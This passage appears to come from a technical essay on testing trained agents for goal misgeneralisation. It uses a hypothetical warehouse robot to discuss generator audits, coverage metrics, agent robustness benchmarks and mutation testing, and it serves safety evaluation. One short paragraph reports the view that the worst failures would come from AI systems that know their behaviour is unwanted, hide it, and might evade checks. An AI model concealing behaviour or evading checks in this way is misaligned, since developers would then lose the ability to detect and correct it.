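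Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these programs with ordinary training in three maze games. In the first, the cheese was usually in one corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour until the share reached about 10% in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, every version of the regret search worked at 1%, and some worked below that. The best version worked in all three games at every share tested.

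That best version relied on a separate program that a warehouse developer would not have. The program calculated the highest possible score in each level, which in the keys game meant checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Without it, the search has to use the best score that the agent has ever achieved in the level. In the keys game, an agent rarely gets a high score by chance when chests are scarce, so the search underestimated the agent's regret in the levels that mattered, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

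The search also failed when the training mix contained no separating levels and the edits could not create any. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL worked even without separating levels at the start. Some trained agents still failed at particular cheese positions when the researchers tested them on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was.

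A tester could use the same search to look for failures in a finished robot. Searching for high regret has an advantage over searching for low scores, because even a perfect agent scores badly in an impossible level. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues set their programs to minimise the score instead, about 80% of the stored levels in the corner game were impossible to solve under most training mixes, compared with about 18% of the levels with the cheese in the corner.

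The method depends on scoring the unusual levels correctly. If the warehouse simulator registers contact only on painted crossings, a robot that hits someone elsewhere will appear to have no regret.

### Other biases in a generator

A regret search drops impossible levels because no agent could have done better in them, and many generators remove them in advance. Removing them makes sense in games such as Procgen's, but it can hide a safety problem, because a safe response can exist even when the task is impossible. Suppose the warehouse generator discards every floor on which a fallen pallet blocks the only route. The tests then never check whether the robot waits for help or tries to squeeze past the worker clearing the pallet. Filters against awkward layouts, such as two workers in a narrow aisle, can have the same effect.

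Training and test levels often come from generators with the same rules. This was true of Procgen, where Langosco and colleagues had to change the rules to reveal that the agent had learned the wrong goal. A second generator helps only if it is really different. If a second team writes a new warehouse generator but reuses the first team's code for drawing floors, the new generator will paint the same crossings in the same places.

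People and machines in the simulation may also behave too well. The sphere-visiting agent had only encountered partners that knew the right order, so following them had always worked. Similarly, if every forklift driver in a warehouse simulation gave way to the robot, a robot that never gives way would pass its tests without a collision.

Some of the missing factors are settings that nobody thought of as factors. Shah and colleagues built a grid game in which an agent collects apples and uses shields to destroy monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and then tested it on 200-step episodes. Later in these longer episodes, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. Episode length, which looks like a technical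 setting, determined how much the agent experienced a world without monsters during training. Similarly, a warehouse test that ends after one delivery cannot show what the robot does after it has left forty bins in an aisle.

Generators that reuse real photographs or scans can also inherit regularities from them. Shah and colleagues describe a skin lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. In a warehouse generator, the scans of workers might all come from one studio and have the same lighting on the face.

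Other hazards exist only when two objects touch or overlap. Many generators place objects one at a time and reject any position that overlaps an existing one. The warehouse tests may then include plenty of workers and pallet trucks, but never a worker bending over a truck with one arm under the load. A pairwise coverage report would still count "worker standing still" and "pallet truck" as tested together, even if they were always ten metres apart. To fix this, the developer has to add the relationship between the objects as a factor, with levels such as "apart", "touching" and "one hidden behind the other".

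Unlike skewed frequencies, gaps that come from the program's rules never close, however many environments the developer draws.

### Auditing the generator

An audit starts by looking for constants, which are items that have the same value in every environment. The developer saves everything the simulator records about each of the 3,000 environments, including object positions, colours, sizes, timings and the behaviour of other vehicles, and counts how many different values each item takes. Some constants won't appear in the saved data because the program has no variable for them. If it can draw only standing figures, for example, it may not record posture. Someone therefore also has to read the code and watch a sample of the environments, looking for anything a visitor to a real warehouse would find odd.

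Most constants are harmless, and the developer can test the doubtful ones by changing them one at a time and running the robot again. Shah and colleagues suggested a larger version of this test for future research, to measure what fraction of the features fixed in training cause goal misgeneralization when they change.

The developer then looks for features that move together. Suppose a count of the 3,000 environments gives this result:

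| | Crossing painted | No crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Worker in the robot's path | 1,200 | 0 |
| No worker in the path | 0 | 1,800 |

A standard measure of association between two yes-or-no features is the phi coefficient. With the four counts labelled a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it is

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The phi coefficient is 0 when the features are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together, as they do here. Cramér's V measures the same association for features with more than two levels. Neither measure will detect a rule that involves three features, so the developer can also train a simple model, such as a decision tree, to predict each feature from all the others. If the model predicts a feature correctly almost every time, the generator probably contains a rule linking that feature to the others.

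The measure helps find suspicious pairs, but it is a poor guide to whether the developer has fixed them. The count in the cell that used to be empty is a better guide. Suppose the developer adds 30 environments in which a worker crosses the robot's path where there is no painted crossing. φ falls only from 1 to 0.98, although the tests are much better. A robot that hits the worker in half of such cases has about a one-in-a-billion chance of passing all 30. If the robot does pass, the zero-failure formula supports a contact rate below about 9.5% in environments of that kind, provided that the developer drew them at random.

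Imperfect associations also matter, and a developer who looks only for values of exactly 1 will miss them. In the keys game, collecting keys tended to go with opening chests but did not always, and in the maze, location remained a guide even after it became unreliable.

For each constant or association, the developer writes down a rival rule that would also pass the tests, such as "stop at yellow crossings" or "stop for upright shapes". Readable policies make this easier. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a grid task in which the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The agent's policy was a decision tree, so the researchers could see from reading it that the agent had not learned the general task. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. By the stricter definitions above, getting stuck may count as a loss of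 skill, but reading the policy exposed the problem before the test did. Most agents use neural networks, which can't be read this way.

Armstrong and colleagues automated the search for a rival rule in CoinRun. Their proprietary method, ACE, compared training images with images from 50 levels where the coin had moved, without using reward information from those levels. It produced two candidate aims, reaching the coin and reaching the right end, and a person chose between them. The retrained agent collected the coin in 71.7% of new levels, up from 59.1%. The method needed images in which the coin had moved, which CoinRun's usual generator cannot produce.

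The last step is to build environments in which the two rules lead to different actions. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the CoinRun level passable to find out whether their agent was going right or heading for the wall. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which ruled out the wall as its aim. Yet the agent's critic, which predicts future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different wrong rules, so a tester who examined only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

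The test should also produce different outcomes for intended and wrong behaviour. An agent that only runs right will pick up any coin in its way, so a coin behind the agent is a better test. If the tester has to use random positions, testing on several levels helps, because an agent that collects 59% of randomly placed coins has only about a 0.5% chance of collecting ten out of ten.

A robot may follow more than one wrong rule at once. It might stop for a crossing or for a high-visibility vest, and ignore a worker only when both are missing. The developer should therefore add "crossing present" and "crossing absent" to the factor list and rebuild the covering array, so that unmarked floors occur with every kind of clothing. The developer should also repeat the association check on the new environments, because they may contain a new regularity, such as all the unmarked floors being in wide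 aisles.

Testing needs far fewer separating environments than training. In the maze games, up to 10% of training levels had to separate the two aims before ordinary training produced the right one, but a few dozen clear cases can expose a wrong aim in a finished agent. If the developer retrains the robot on some of these environments, the final test needs new environments that also vary in other ways.

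### Are there too many rival rules to check?

A sceptic can object that the audit never ends, because for any finite set of tests, countless rules agree on every test and disagree elsewhere. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises a version of this. If two goals call for the same best behaviour in every training situation, training may produce a highly capable agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations. Shah and colleagues accept that developers cannot anticipate every relevant kind of variation, and point out that developers often miss the variation that matters even for image classifiers, which have a much simpler task than a robot.

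The objection is logically correct, but one test can rule out many rules at once. If a robot reliably stops for workers on unmarked floors, it isn't following any rule that requires a crossing, whether that rule depends on yellow paint, stripes, or stripes with something moving on them. The developer therefore needs a list of the features that might matter, which is much shorter than a list of all the rules that could use them.

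Networks are also more likely to learn some rules than others. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Nothing in training had determined these choices, but they were fairly consistent. For each agent, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents that had trained on two goals in succession kept some preference for the first.

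How prominently a feature appears in the agent's input also affects which aim the agent learns. In the cheese-and-dish game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues normally gave the agent six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. When they gave it one copy of each, even ordinary training mostly produced the right aim. A developer with limited time should therefore start with the most conspicuous features that accompany a hazard, such as bright floor paint.

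Such rankings do not transfer reliably between systems. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young usually found the opposite in their mazes, although both groups used image-processing networks and the same learning algorithm. Brown and Young also tested only one kind of network in one kind of maze, with one training run for each agent. A prediction that is right for 90% of pairs can help a tester decide what to try first, but it can't justify leaving a plausible rule untested when the tolerated contact rate is 1 in 1,000.

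Shah and colleagues answer the objection differently. They expect the worst failures to come from AI systems that know their behaviour is unwanted and hide it. Developers could then look for signs of that knowledge inside the system instead of trying to anticipate every situation, although a system might learn to evade those checks too. This approach doesn't help with a robot that stops at yellow paint, because the robot isn't hiding any such knowledge. There, the developer has to vary the paint, and any feature the generator still holds fixed limits the conditions the safety claim can cover.

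## Comparing generated environments with real conditions of use

An audit can show that a generator never produces a kneeling worker, but not how often workers kneel in a real warehouse. To find that out, the developer has to compare the generated environments with a sample of real ones.

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) made an early comparison of this kind with four arcade-style games. Each game had five human-designed levels, which the researchers studied before writing its level generator. The generators could produce between about 10^8 and 10^24 different levels, depending on the difficulty setting, and agents trained on a new level in every episode. The table shows the trained agents' scores on new generated levels and on the human-designed ones, as a percentage of the highest possible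 score. For each game, it reports results from the more successful training method.

| Game | Generated, medium difficulty | Generated, highest difficulty | Five human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 81 | 57 | 0 on all five |
| Solarfox | 67 | 63 | 45 to 76 |
| Zelda | 87 | 66 | 11 to 47 |
| Boulderdash | 46 | 28 | 10 to 20 |

In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, the score is the share of levels won. The agents won most of the generated levels and none of the human-designed ones. In Solarfox, the scores carried over well to human-designed levels, although that result comes from a single trained agent. A tester who saw only the results on generated levels could not have known which game's scores would carry over.

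Justesen and colleagues looked for an explanation by plotting the levels. They listed which object stood on each square of a level, then used principal component analysis to reduce each list to two numbers while keeping as much of the variation between levels as possible. One human-designed Frogs level lay far from the 1,000 generated levels. It has a river in the row where the player starts, which the generator never produces. The other four lay near a group of generated levels, but the agents lost those too, and the researchers could not say exactly why. In Boulderdash, all five human-designed levels lay far from the generated ones, yet the agent still did clearly better on them than a player making random moves.

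A plot like this can reveal a gap such as the river, but distances on it predict failure poorly because they mainly reflect whatever varies most between levels, which may not be what the agent depends on. A warehouse developer would do better to compare named conditions, which requires a generator that labels them.

### The debate over purely generated benchmarks

Kirk and colleagues argue against benchmarks in which the seed is the only control. Researchers using one can choose how many levels to train on and very little else. If an agent's score drops on new levels, they cannot tell whether the layout, the enemies or both caused the drop without labelling the levels or analysing how the generator works. They also cannot easily confirm that the test levels contain any combination of features the agent has not already seen. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks measure overall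 generalisation but make it difficult to work on any particular weakness.

There is also a good case for generated environments, and Kirk and colleagues make part of it themselves. A program is often the only practical way to get enough variety in layouts, and they think testing on held-out seeds, rather than on the training levels, should be normal practice in reinforcement learning. The Zelda results support them, because they show that small handmade sets are easy to memorise. An agent trained on one human-designed level scored 6.97 out of 8 on it, but did worse than random play on three of the other four. Training on four human-designed levels gave near-perfect scores on those four and 1.91 out of 8 on the fifth. Testing on random seeds also lets evaluators put a statistical limit on the failure rate, which they cannot do with a set of hand-picked situations.

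Kirk and colleagues recommend having a program fill in an environment's details while the researcher controls the main factors. In Obstacle Tower, a benchmark they cite, a program lays out the floors but researchers can set the visual features. In MiniHack, researchers can specify as much of a level as they want and let the program complete the rest.

For safety testing, combining seeds with controls seems clearly better than using seeds alone. The warehouse developer can still draw 3,000 environments at random to estimate the failure rate, and can also try to rebuild a particular real delivery in the simulator. With seeds alone, the developer would have to search billions of floors for one that matched. But a lighting control can only select lighting that the generator can produce. The Frogs generator had a difficulty control, but none of its settings put a river under the player.

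### Set-difference coverage

Ordinary t-way coverage compares a set of tests with every valid combination on the developer's list. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing two data sets with each other instead. For data sets A and B, the set-difference coverage is

SDCC(A, B) = (t-way combinations in A but not in B) / (t-way combinations in A)

The result is 0 if B contains every combination that A contains, and 1 if they have none in common. The order of A and B matters. For example, suppose a developer has four generated environments and records of three real deliveries, described by three factors.

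| Record | Lighting | Floor | Camera lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated 1 | bright | dry | clean |
| Generated 2 | bright | wet | clean |
| Generated 3 | dark | dry | clean |
| Generated 4 | dark | dry | partly covered |
| Real 1 | bright | dry | clean |
| Real 2 | dark | wet | clean |
| Real 3 | dark | dry | clean |

The real deliveries contain seven different pairs of levels. All but one, "dark" with "wet", also occur in the generated environments, so SDCC(real, generated) is 1/7, or 14%. The generated environments contain nine pairs, and three of them never occur in the real deliveries: "bright" with "wet", "dark" with "partly covered", and "dry" with "partly covered". SDCC(generated, real) is therefore 3/9, or 33%.

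The smaller figure is the worrying one because it means that the robot will meet a pair of conditions in use that nobody tested. The larger figure may only mean that the developer tested some situations that rarely occur in this warehouse, or that three deliveries are too few to include them. With 3,000 generated environments and 300 real deliveries, SDCC(generated, real) would be above zero even if both came from the same distribution, because the smaller set is less likely to include rare combinations.

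Both figures count combinations, not deliveries. The missing pair is one of seven pairs, but it occurs in one of the three real deliveries. It would still be one of seven if only one of a thousand recorded deliveries had been dark and wet. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, point out that recording only whether a combination is present gives too little information about a model that learns from repetition. In their pilot study, uneven frequencies in the training data sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect.

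Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, offer a partial remedy. Their definition can also flag a combination that occurs in both data sets if it is more frequent in one by over a chosen factor. They also note that some combinations are missing from both sets, a problem that no comparison of the two can solve. Records from a self-driving vehicle might include snow under cloud and dry roads in sunshine, but never snow in sunshine.

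### Aircraft in two halves of California

Lanus and colleagues tried the measure on satellite images, where the task was to decide whether an image contained an aircraft. According to Kuhn, a model trained on 21,151 images from Southern California lost accuracy on images from Northern California, while a model trained on only 10,849 northern images lost none on southern ones.

Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, give the counts behind the explanation. They described each image by 12 features of its colour and brightness, divided each feature into three bins, and paired every bin with the label "plane" or "no plane", giving 72 possible pairs. The southern images contained 60 of these pairs and the northern images 67. Eight of the 67 northern pairs were missing from the south (12%), but only one of the 60 southern pairs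 was missing from the north (2%). All eight pairs missing from the south involved planes, such as a plane in an image with very little red, so the southern model was never trained on planes in those conditions.

Kuhn, Raunak, Kacker and colleagues write in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that the measure could have predicted this result. Perhaps it could, but with one pair of regions there was only one prediction to test, and a random guess would be right half the time. Kuhn is more careful in his talk, where he says much more work is needed on how these differences relate to accuracy.

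The 2020 talk also reports a test of whether the missing combinations help a developer decide which images to collect. The southern model was right on 93% of northern images. When the researchers added 146 northern images that contained missing combinations of five levels, accuracy rose to 96%, compared with 95% for the same number of random northern images. A slightly larger set, chosen without using the labels, raised accuracy to 97%, compared with 95% for random images.

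These gains are small, and the design favoured the targeted method. Moving an image into the training set also removed it from the test set, so the targeted method's test set lacked the oddest images. If the model would have got all 146 of them wrong, dropping them would by itself raise accuracy from 95% to about 96.3%. A fairer comparison would have tested both models on the same northern images.

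The researchers also used a method that needed no named features, training a network to compress each image into a short list of numbers and measuring distances between those lists. The misclassified northern planes lay apart from the southern ones. But the average score for the northern region as a whole was −12.1, against −11.8 for comparisons between random parts of the southern data, and this gap was far smaller than the spread within either group. An overall distance can therefore look reassuring even when a small class of unusual cases causes the errors.

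### Rotated digits

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 images at each of six rotation angles. They described every image by four factors: which digit it showed, whether the digit contained a closed loop, how much ink it had, and a region number. To define the regions, they compressed the images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then reduced the compressed images to two dimensions and divided the resulting square into 25 regions.

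| Rotation | Accuracy | Share of upright pairs missing from rotated images | Share of rotated pairs missing from upright images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 15° | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 45° | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 60° | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 75° | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 90° | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The last column measures what is new in the test, which is what a safety tester would want to know, and it hardly follows accuracy. It is 0.07 both at 15 degrees, where the network is nearly always right, and at 75 degrees, where it is wrong four times out of five. A developer who had looked only for new conditions would have had no warning of this drop in accuracy. The third column, which Cody and colleagues emphasise, rises steadily as accuracy falls, but it measures which training conditions are missing from the test.

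The steady rise in the third column is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers changed only the angle, in even steps. Anything else that grows with the angle would correlate with the falling accuracy just as closely.

The result depended on the choice of factors. Rotating a digit doesn't change its label or its loop, and barely changes the amount of ink, so only the region number could reflect the rotation. When Cody and colleagues left out the region number, the correlation disappeared. They also needed the rotated images to draw the regions. A warehouse developer who chose the wrong factors would get a low difference and no sign that the factors were the cause.

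The experiment does give useful results for individual images. An image counted as "covered" if every pair of levels in it also occurred in the upright images. At 45 degrees the network got 49% of covered images and 18% of uncovered images right. At 90 degrees the figures were 21% and 9%. Uncovered images were harder at every angle, so they are a sensible place to look for failures. But coverage did not make an image safe, since the network got 79% of covered images wrong at 90 degrees.

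Counting images instead of pairs also showed a larger difference between two networks. Cody and colleagues compared a network trained only at 15 degrees with one trained at 0, 15 and 30, and tested both at 30, 45 and 60. The share of test pairs missing from training was similar, at 7.8% for the first network and 7.0% for the second. But 1,337 of the 30,000 test images were uncovered for the first network and only 232 for the second. The second network was also more accurate on covered images, 85% against 75%, although it was trained on more images and its training included one of the three test angles.

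### What the digits prove about coverage

Cody and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal of *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), by Zenan Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues found no correlation between neuron coverage and errors on natural inputs. They also argue that coverage criteria divide the input space so finely that natural examples are sparse in it, while adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool the network, appear throughout it.

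Cody and colleagues make two points in reply. The first is that set-difference coverage compares one collection of natural inputs with another, so the huge number of unnatural combinations never enters the calculation. This is a fair answer to the argument about sparse natural examples and a real advantage of the measure. The second is that their table falsifies Li and colleagues' finding of no correlation, but it doesn't, because the two groups measured different things. Li and colleagues examined activity inside networks, while Cody and colleagues examined four features of the data, one of which they added because it responds to rotation. They argue that looking at the data amounts to looking at a network's input layer, but a hand-picked description of an image is not the input layer. They also concede that the criticism may be true of the methods it was aimed at.

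Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, tested the idea on six more data sets, including wines, rice grains and breast tumours. They separated the test cases that a classifier got right from those it got wrong, and measured how many of the training combinations were missing from each group. The two groups nearly always differed, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the data set. Learning new features that pull the classes apart improved the measure in 10 of 18 comparisons and made it worse in three, all on the rice data.

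Group size may explain part of the difference. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, it makes one-ninth as many errors as correct classifications, and a smaller group will lack more combinations regardless of its contents. This would also make the difference grow as classifiers become more accurate, which is what Cody and Freeman observed. Comparing the errors with an equally large random sample of successes would show how much of the difference is due to group size.

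Set-difference coverage is still worth computing for the warehouse as a way to list mismatches between real and generated conditions. The developer can act on an entry such as "dark and wet: 14 real deliveries, no generated environments." A single coverage percentage, in either direction, is not reliable enough to support a safety claim.

### Agents whose surroundings change

Language-model agents work in environments that are hard to describe with a dozen factors. A terminal agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, and its success can depend on a file's location, a program's version or a folder's permissions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents AGNI, a system that looks for such dependencies and breaks them.

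AGNI starts with a task that a capable model, GPT-5.5, has already solved. It examines the successful runs for assumptions not stated in the instructions, such as that a certain folder is writable. It then changes the environment to make one assumption false, without changing the instructions or the grading. It keeps the changed task only if the original solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 solves it at least once. Singh and colleagues gave seven models five attempts at each task. The table shows the average success rates.

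| Source of tasks | Pairs of tasks | Original environment | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% |

Results in the original environments were a poor predictor of which model would do better after the environments changed. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the original tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 89.4%, but after the changes DeepSeek led by 74.2% to 61.9%. When the researchers described the change in the instructions, the models recovered about 72% of the lost performance on average. So the models were capable of most of the changed tasks, but had difficulty working out what had changed and how to respond. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 then revised its approach in 78% of runs and Grok in only 47%.

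Training on ordinary tasks widened the gap between original and changed environments. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 such tasks, and its success rate rose from 36% to 57% in original environments but only from 7% to 11% in changed ones. When they replaced half the training tasks with changed versions of the other half, the model reached 29% in changed environments and also did slightly better in the original ones.

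The 53.4% success rate does not estimate success in real use, because AGNI selected only changes that broke a working solution, and most changes to a real computer break nothing. If 2% of real jobs involved a change of this kind, the average on Endless Terminals would fall only from 84.1% to 83.5%. If 30% did, it would fall to 74.9%. A language model judged how plausible each change was, but not how often it would occur, and Singh and colleagues say that their failure rates apply only to these tests. AGNI also discarded every change that GPT-5.5 could not overcome, which biases the success rate upward. Finally, a failure in these tests means that the agent did not finish the task, and an agent that gives up when a folder is locked may be behaving more safely than one that forces it open.

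*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) varies the environment more systematically. Its program, ProEvolve, represents an online shop or an airline booking service as a graph. The points are pieces of data, such as an order number, and the links are tools that lead from one piece to another. Editing the graph creates a new version of the service. An edit can add a capability such as payment by instalments, add a shortcut between existing data, or remove a tool. The program then rewrites the code and data to match and builds new tasks from the edited graph. It produced 200 versions of the shop with 3,000 task set-ups, and 20 versions of the airline with 300.

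Each version differs from the previous one by a known edit, so a tester can trace a drop in performance to that edit. Kirk and colleagues found this very difficult to do with seeds. In one result, agents that kept a memory of earlier versions often used fewer tools but completed less of their tasks, because their memories were out of date.

However, ProEvolve also covers only a limited range of conditions. It makes three kinds of edit and filters out versions whose data, tools and code fail its checks. Real companies sometimes release an update in which a new tool requires a field that the database doesn't have yet. An agent could pass in all 200 versions of the shop without encountering such an update.

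### Estimating the share outside the generator

In the earlier bound, D ≤ W × G + u, the term u is the share of deployment that the generator cannot produce. The developer can estimate u by taking a random sample of real deliveries and trying to rebuild each one in the generator. A delivery counts toward u if no combination of settings and seed can reproduce what mattered about it.

A combination check is a quick first pass, but it covers only the listed factors, so someone also has to look at the recordings. The check can also wrongly flag a combination that the generator can produce, but so rarely that it doesn't appear in the 3,000 generated environments. Such a combination should be counted under W, the largest ratio between real and generated frequencies.

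Suppose the developer samples 300 deliveries and cannot rebuild 6 of them. The estimate of u is 6/300, or 2%. The exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 4.3% at 97.5% confidence. Using 97.5% for G as well keeps the combined confidence at 95% or more, and 3,000 clean runs then limit G to about 0.12%. Even if W were known to be 1, the total would be

D ≤ 0.12% + 4.3% ≈ 4.4%

This limit is 44 times the 0.1% contact rate allowed by the claim about the robot, and nearly all of it comes from the 300 real deliveries rather than the 3,000 simulated ones. Even if the developer could rebuild all 300 in the generator, the limit on u would still be 1.2%. Getting it below 0.1% would require almost 3,700 real deliveries, with none outside the generator's range.

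The bound assumes that the robot hits someone in every outside delivery, which is far too pessimistic. The developer can get a more realistic estimate by adding the missing situations to the generator and testing the robot in them. Suppose three of the six outside deliveries involved a kneeling worker, and the other three involved a visiting child, a cable across the aisle and water dripping onto the robot. Three of these four kinds of situation appeared only once, so the Good-Turing method estimates that 3/300, or 1%, of deliveries will still involve a kind missing from the generator after all four are added. To check the improved generator, the developer needs a new sample, because the generator now includes every kind of situation found in the old one.

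The same recordings help with W. For a named pair of conditions, the developer can simply divide the real frequency by the generated one. To search more widely, the developer can mix equal numbers of real and generated descriptions and train a classifier to estimate the probability c that a description is real. If a situation has frequency d in deployment and g in the generator, then c = d / (d + g), which rearranges to

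d / g = c / (1 − c)

In the earlier example, a wet floor with a partly covered lens occurred in 1 in 200 real deliveries and 1 in 10,000 generated ones. An ideal classifier would give that combination a c of 0.98, from which the formula gives the ratio of 50. The classifier should work from descriptions of the conditions, because it could tell real images from generated ones by recognising computer graphics. A sample of 300 real deliveries would contain the combination only once or twice, so the largest ratios, which set W, are also the least certain.

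### Why a sample taken before launch can mislead

All of these estimates assume that the sampled deliveries represent later use. Before launch, the developer can record only what is available, often the day shift at a site that volunteered. Suppose 1% of day deliveries and 5% of night deliveries fall outside the generator, and nights make up 40% of the work. The true share is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5%, or 2.6%. As a sample of day deliveries grows, its estimate will converge on 1% rather than 2.6%.

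If the developer knows how much of the work each shift and season represents, sampling each one separately and weighting the results by those proportions corrects this kind of bias. The recorded deliveries also need to be spread over time, because 300 recordings from one week with a leaking roof are closer to one observation of the weather than to 300.

The robot will also change the warehouse, which is a harder problem. Before launch, people push the bins, and workers make eye contact with them at corners. After a few months with a robot that always stops, some workers will probably start stepping out in front of it. Recordings made before launch can't contain that behaviour. Software agents change their users' behaviour too. As the agents improve, users hand over longer tasks and supervise them less, while the tools around the agents change with each update.

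A supervised trial with the real robot captures some of these reactions, and the developer can keep sampling after launch to catch later ones. But supervision can bias the sample. For example, if the supervisor mops up spills before the robot arrives, the sample will contain no wet floors.

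## Checking that the tests would catch an unsafe agent

Comparing generated environments with real deliveries can show whether the tests contain the right situations, but not whether a dangerous robot would fail in them. The direct way to find out is to build some dangerous robots and run the same tests on them. This is mutation analysis, which software engineers have used on ordinary programs since the 1970s.

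### Mutants and the mutation score

A mutant is a deliberately faulty copy of the system. In an ordinary program, the fault is usually a tiny edit, such as changing "less than" to "greater than". The tester runs the existing tests on each mutant. A mutant is killed if at least one test gives a different result on it than on the original program, and survives otherwise.

Some edits make no difference to behaviour. Raising the warehouse robot's software speed limit from 3 to 4 metres per second changes nothing if its motor can't exceed 2. Testers call such a mutant equivalent and leave it out of the count:

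mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Suppose the developer runs five mutants of the robot through the original 3,000 environments. Every worker in them stands upright, and a painted crossing marks the floor wherever a worker is in the robot's path. The unmodified robot had no contacts, so the tests catch a mutant if it has even one.

| Mutant | Contacts in 3,000 runs | Result |
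|---|---|---|
| Person detector switched off | 1,100 | killed |
| Brakes half a second late | 9 | killed |
| Ignores kneeling people | 0 | survives |
| Ignores people where there is no crossing | 0 | survives |
| Software speed limit of 4 m/s | 0 | equivalent |

The tests killed two of the four mutants that count, so the score is 50%. A surviving mutant that ignores kneeling people passed every test, just as the intact robot did, so the intact robot's results are no evidence that it stops for kneeling people.

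The developer should be cautious about calling a surviving mutant equivalent to the original. No program can decide equivalence in every case, and a mutant that passes every test may still be unsafe. If the developer had called the survivor equivalent here and left it out of the score, the score would have been two out of two, or 100%.

### Artificial and real faults

A typical mutant contains one small fault, but real programs go wrong in many ways, so mutation analysis relies on two assumptions. The first is that programmers are competent and understand the task well, so an incorrect program is still close to a correct one (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*). The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests that uncover simple errors are often good at uncovering much more complex ones (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, *Hints on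 Test Data Selection*, 1978).

Some evidence supports using artificial faults to evaluate tests for conventional software. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) cites a 2014 study by Just and colleagues, which found that the mutation score is a useful proxy for how well tests detect real faults, and a 2005 study by Andrews and colleagues with similar findings.

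It is much less clear that the assumptions hold for trained agents. Nobody writes an agent's policy line by line, so there is no particular reason for a wrong policy to be a small edit away from a right one. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives a theorem that shows how much depends on coupling. Let τ be the mutation score, δ the size of the change in behaviour that a real fault causes, and δ₀ a scale based on the average change from one mutation. The probability that the tests detect the real fault is then at least

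τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀))

With a score of 0.9 and a fault of size δ₀, this is 0.9 × 0.63, or 57%. But the theorem assumes the coupling effect, which Bhardwaj acknowledges nobody has validated at scale for agents. The framework includes rules for mutating an agent's prompt, tools, model and context, but its published experiments don't include mutation scores.

Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, provide a little direct evidence on coupling. They trained agents with two faults at once and recorded which test environments caught them. Under one detection rule, 6 of the 12 pairs of faults were caught by fewer environments than caught at least one of the pair's faults separately. Under another rule, this was true of 16 of 23 pairs. In all of these cases, though, at least one environment that caught a single fault also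 caught the pair. This is mildly encouraging, but the experiments covered two simple control tasks and a handful of test environments.

### Mutants of a trained agent

To make a mutant of a trained agent, the tester usually changes a training setting or adds a bug to the training code, then trains a new agent. This takes a lot of compute, and the results are noisy because two agents trained with identical code can behave quite differently.

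Tambon and colleagues therefore trained 20 healthy agents and 20 faulty ones for each fault, and tried three rules for deciding whether a test environment had killed a mutant:

- **Ratio:** the faulty agent earns less than 90% of its healthy partner's reward in at least 80% of the pairs.
- **Reward test:** a statistical test finds a large enough difference between the two groups' rewards.
- **Distance test:** the faulty agents differ from the healthy ones by more than the healthy ones differ among themselves.

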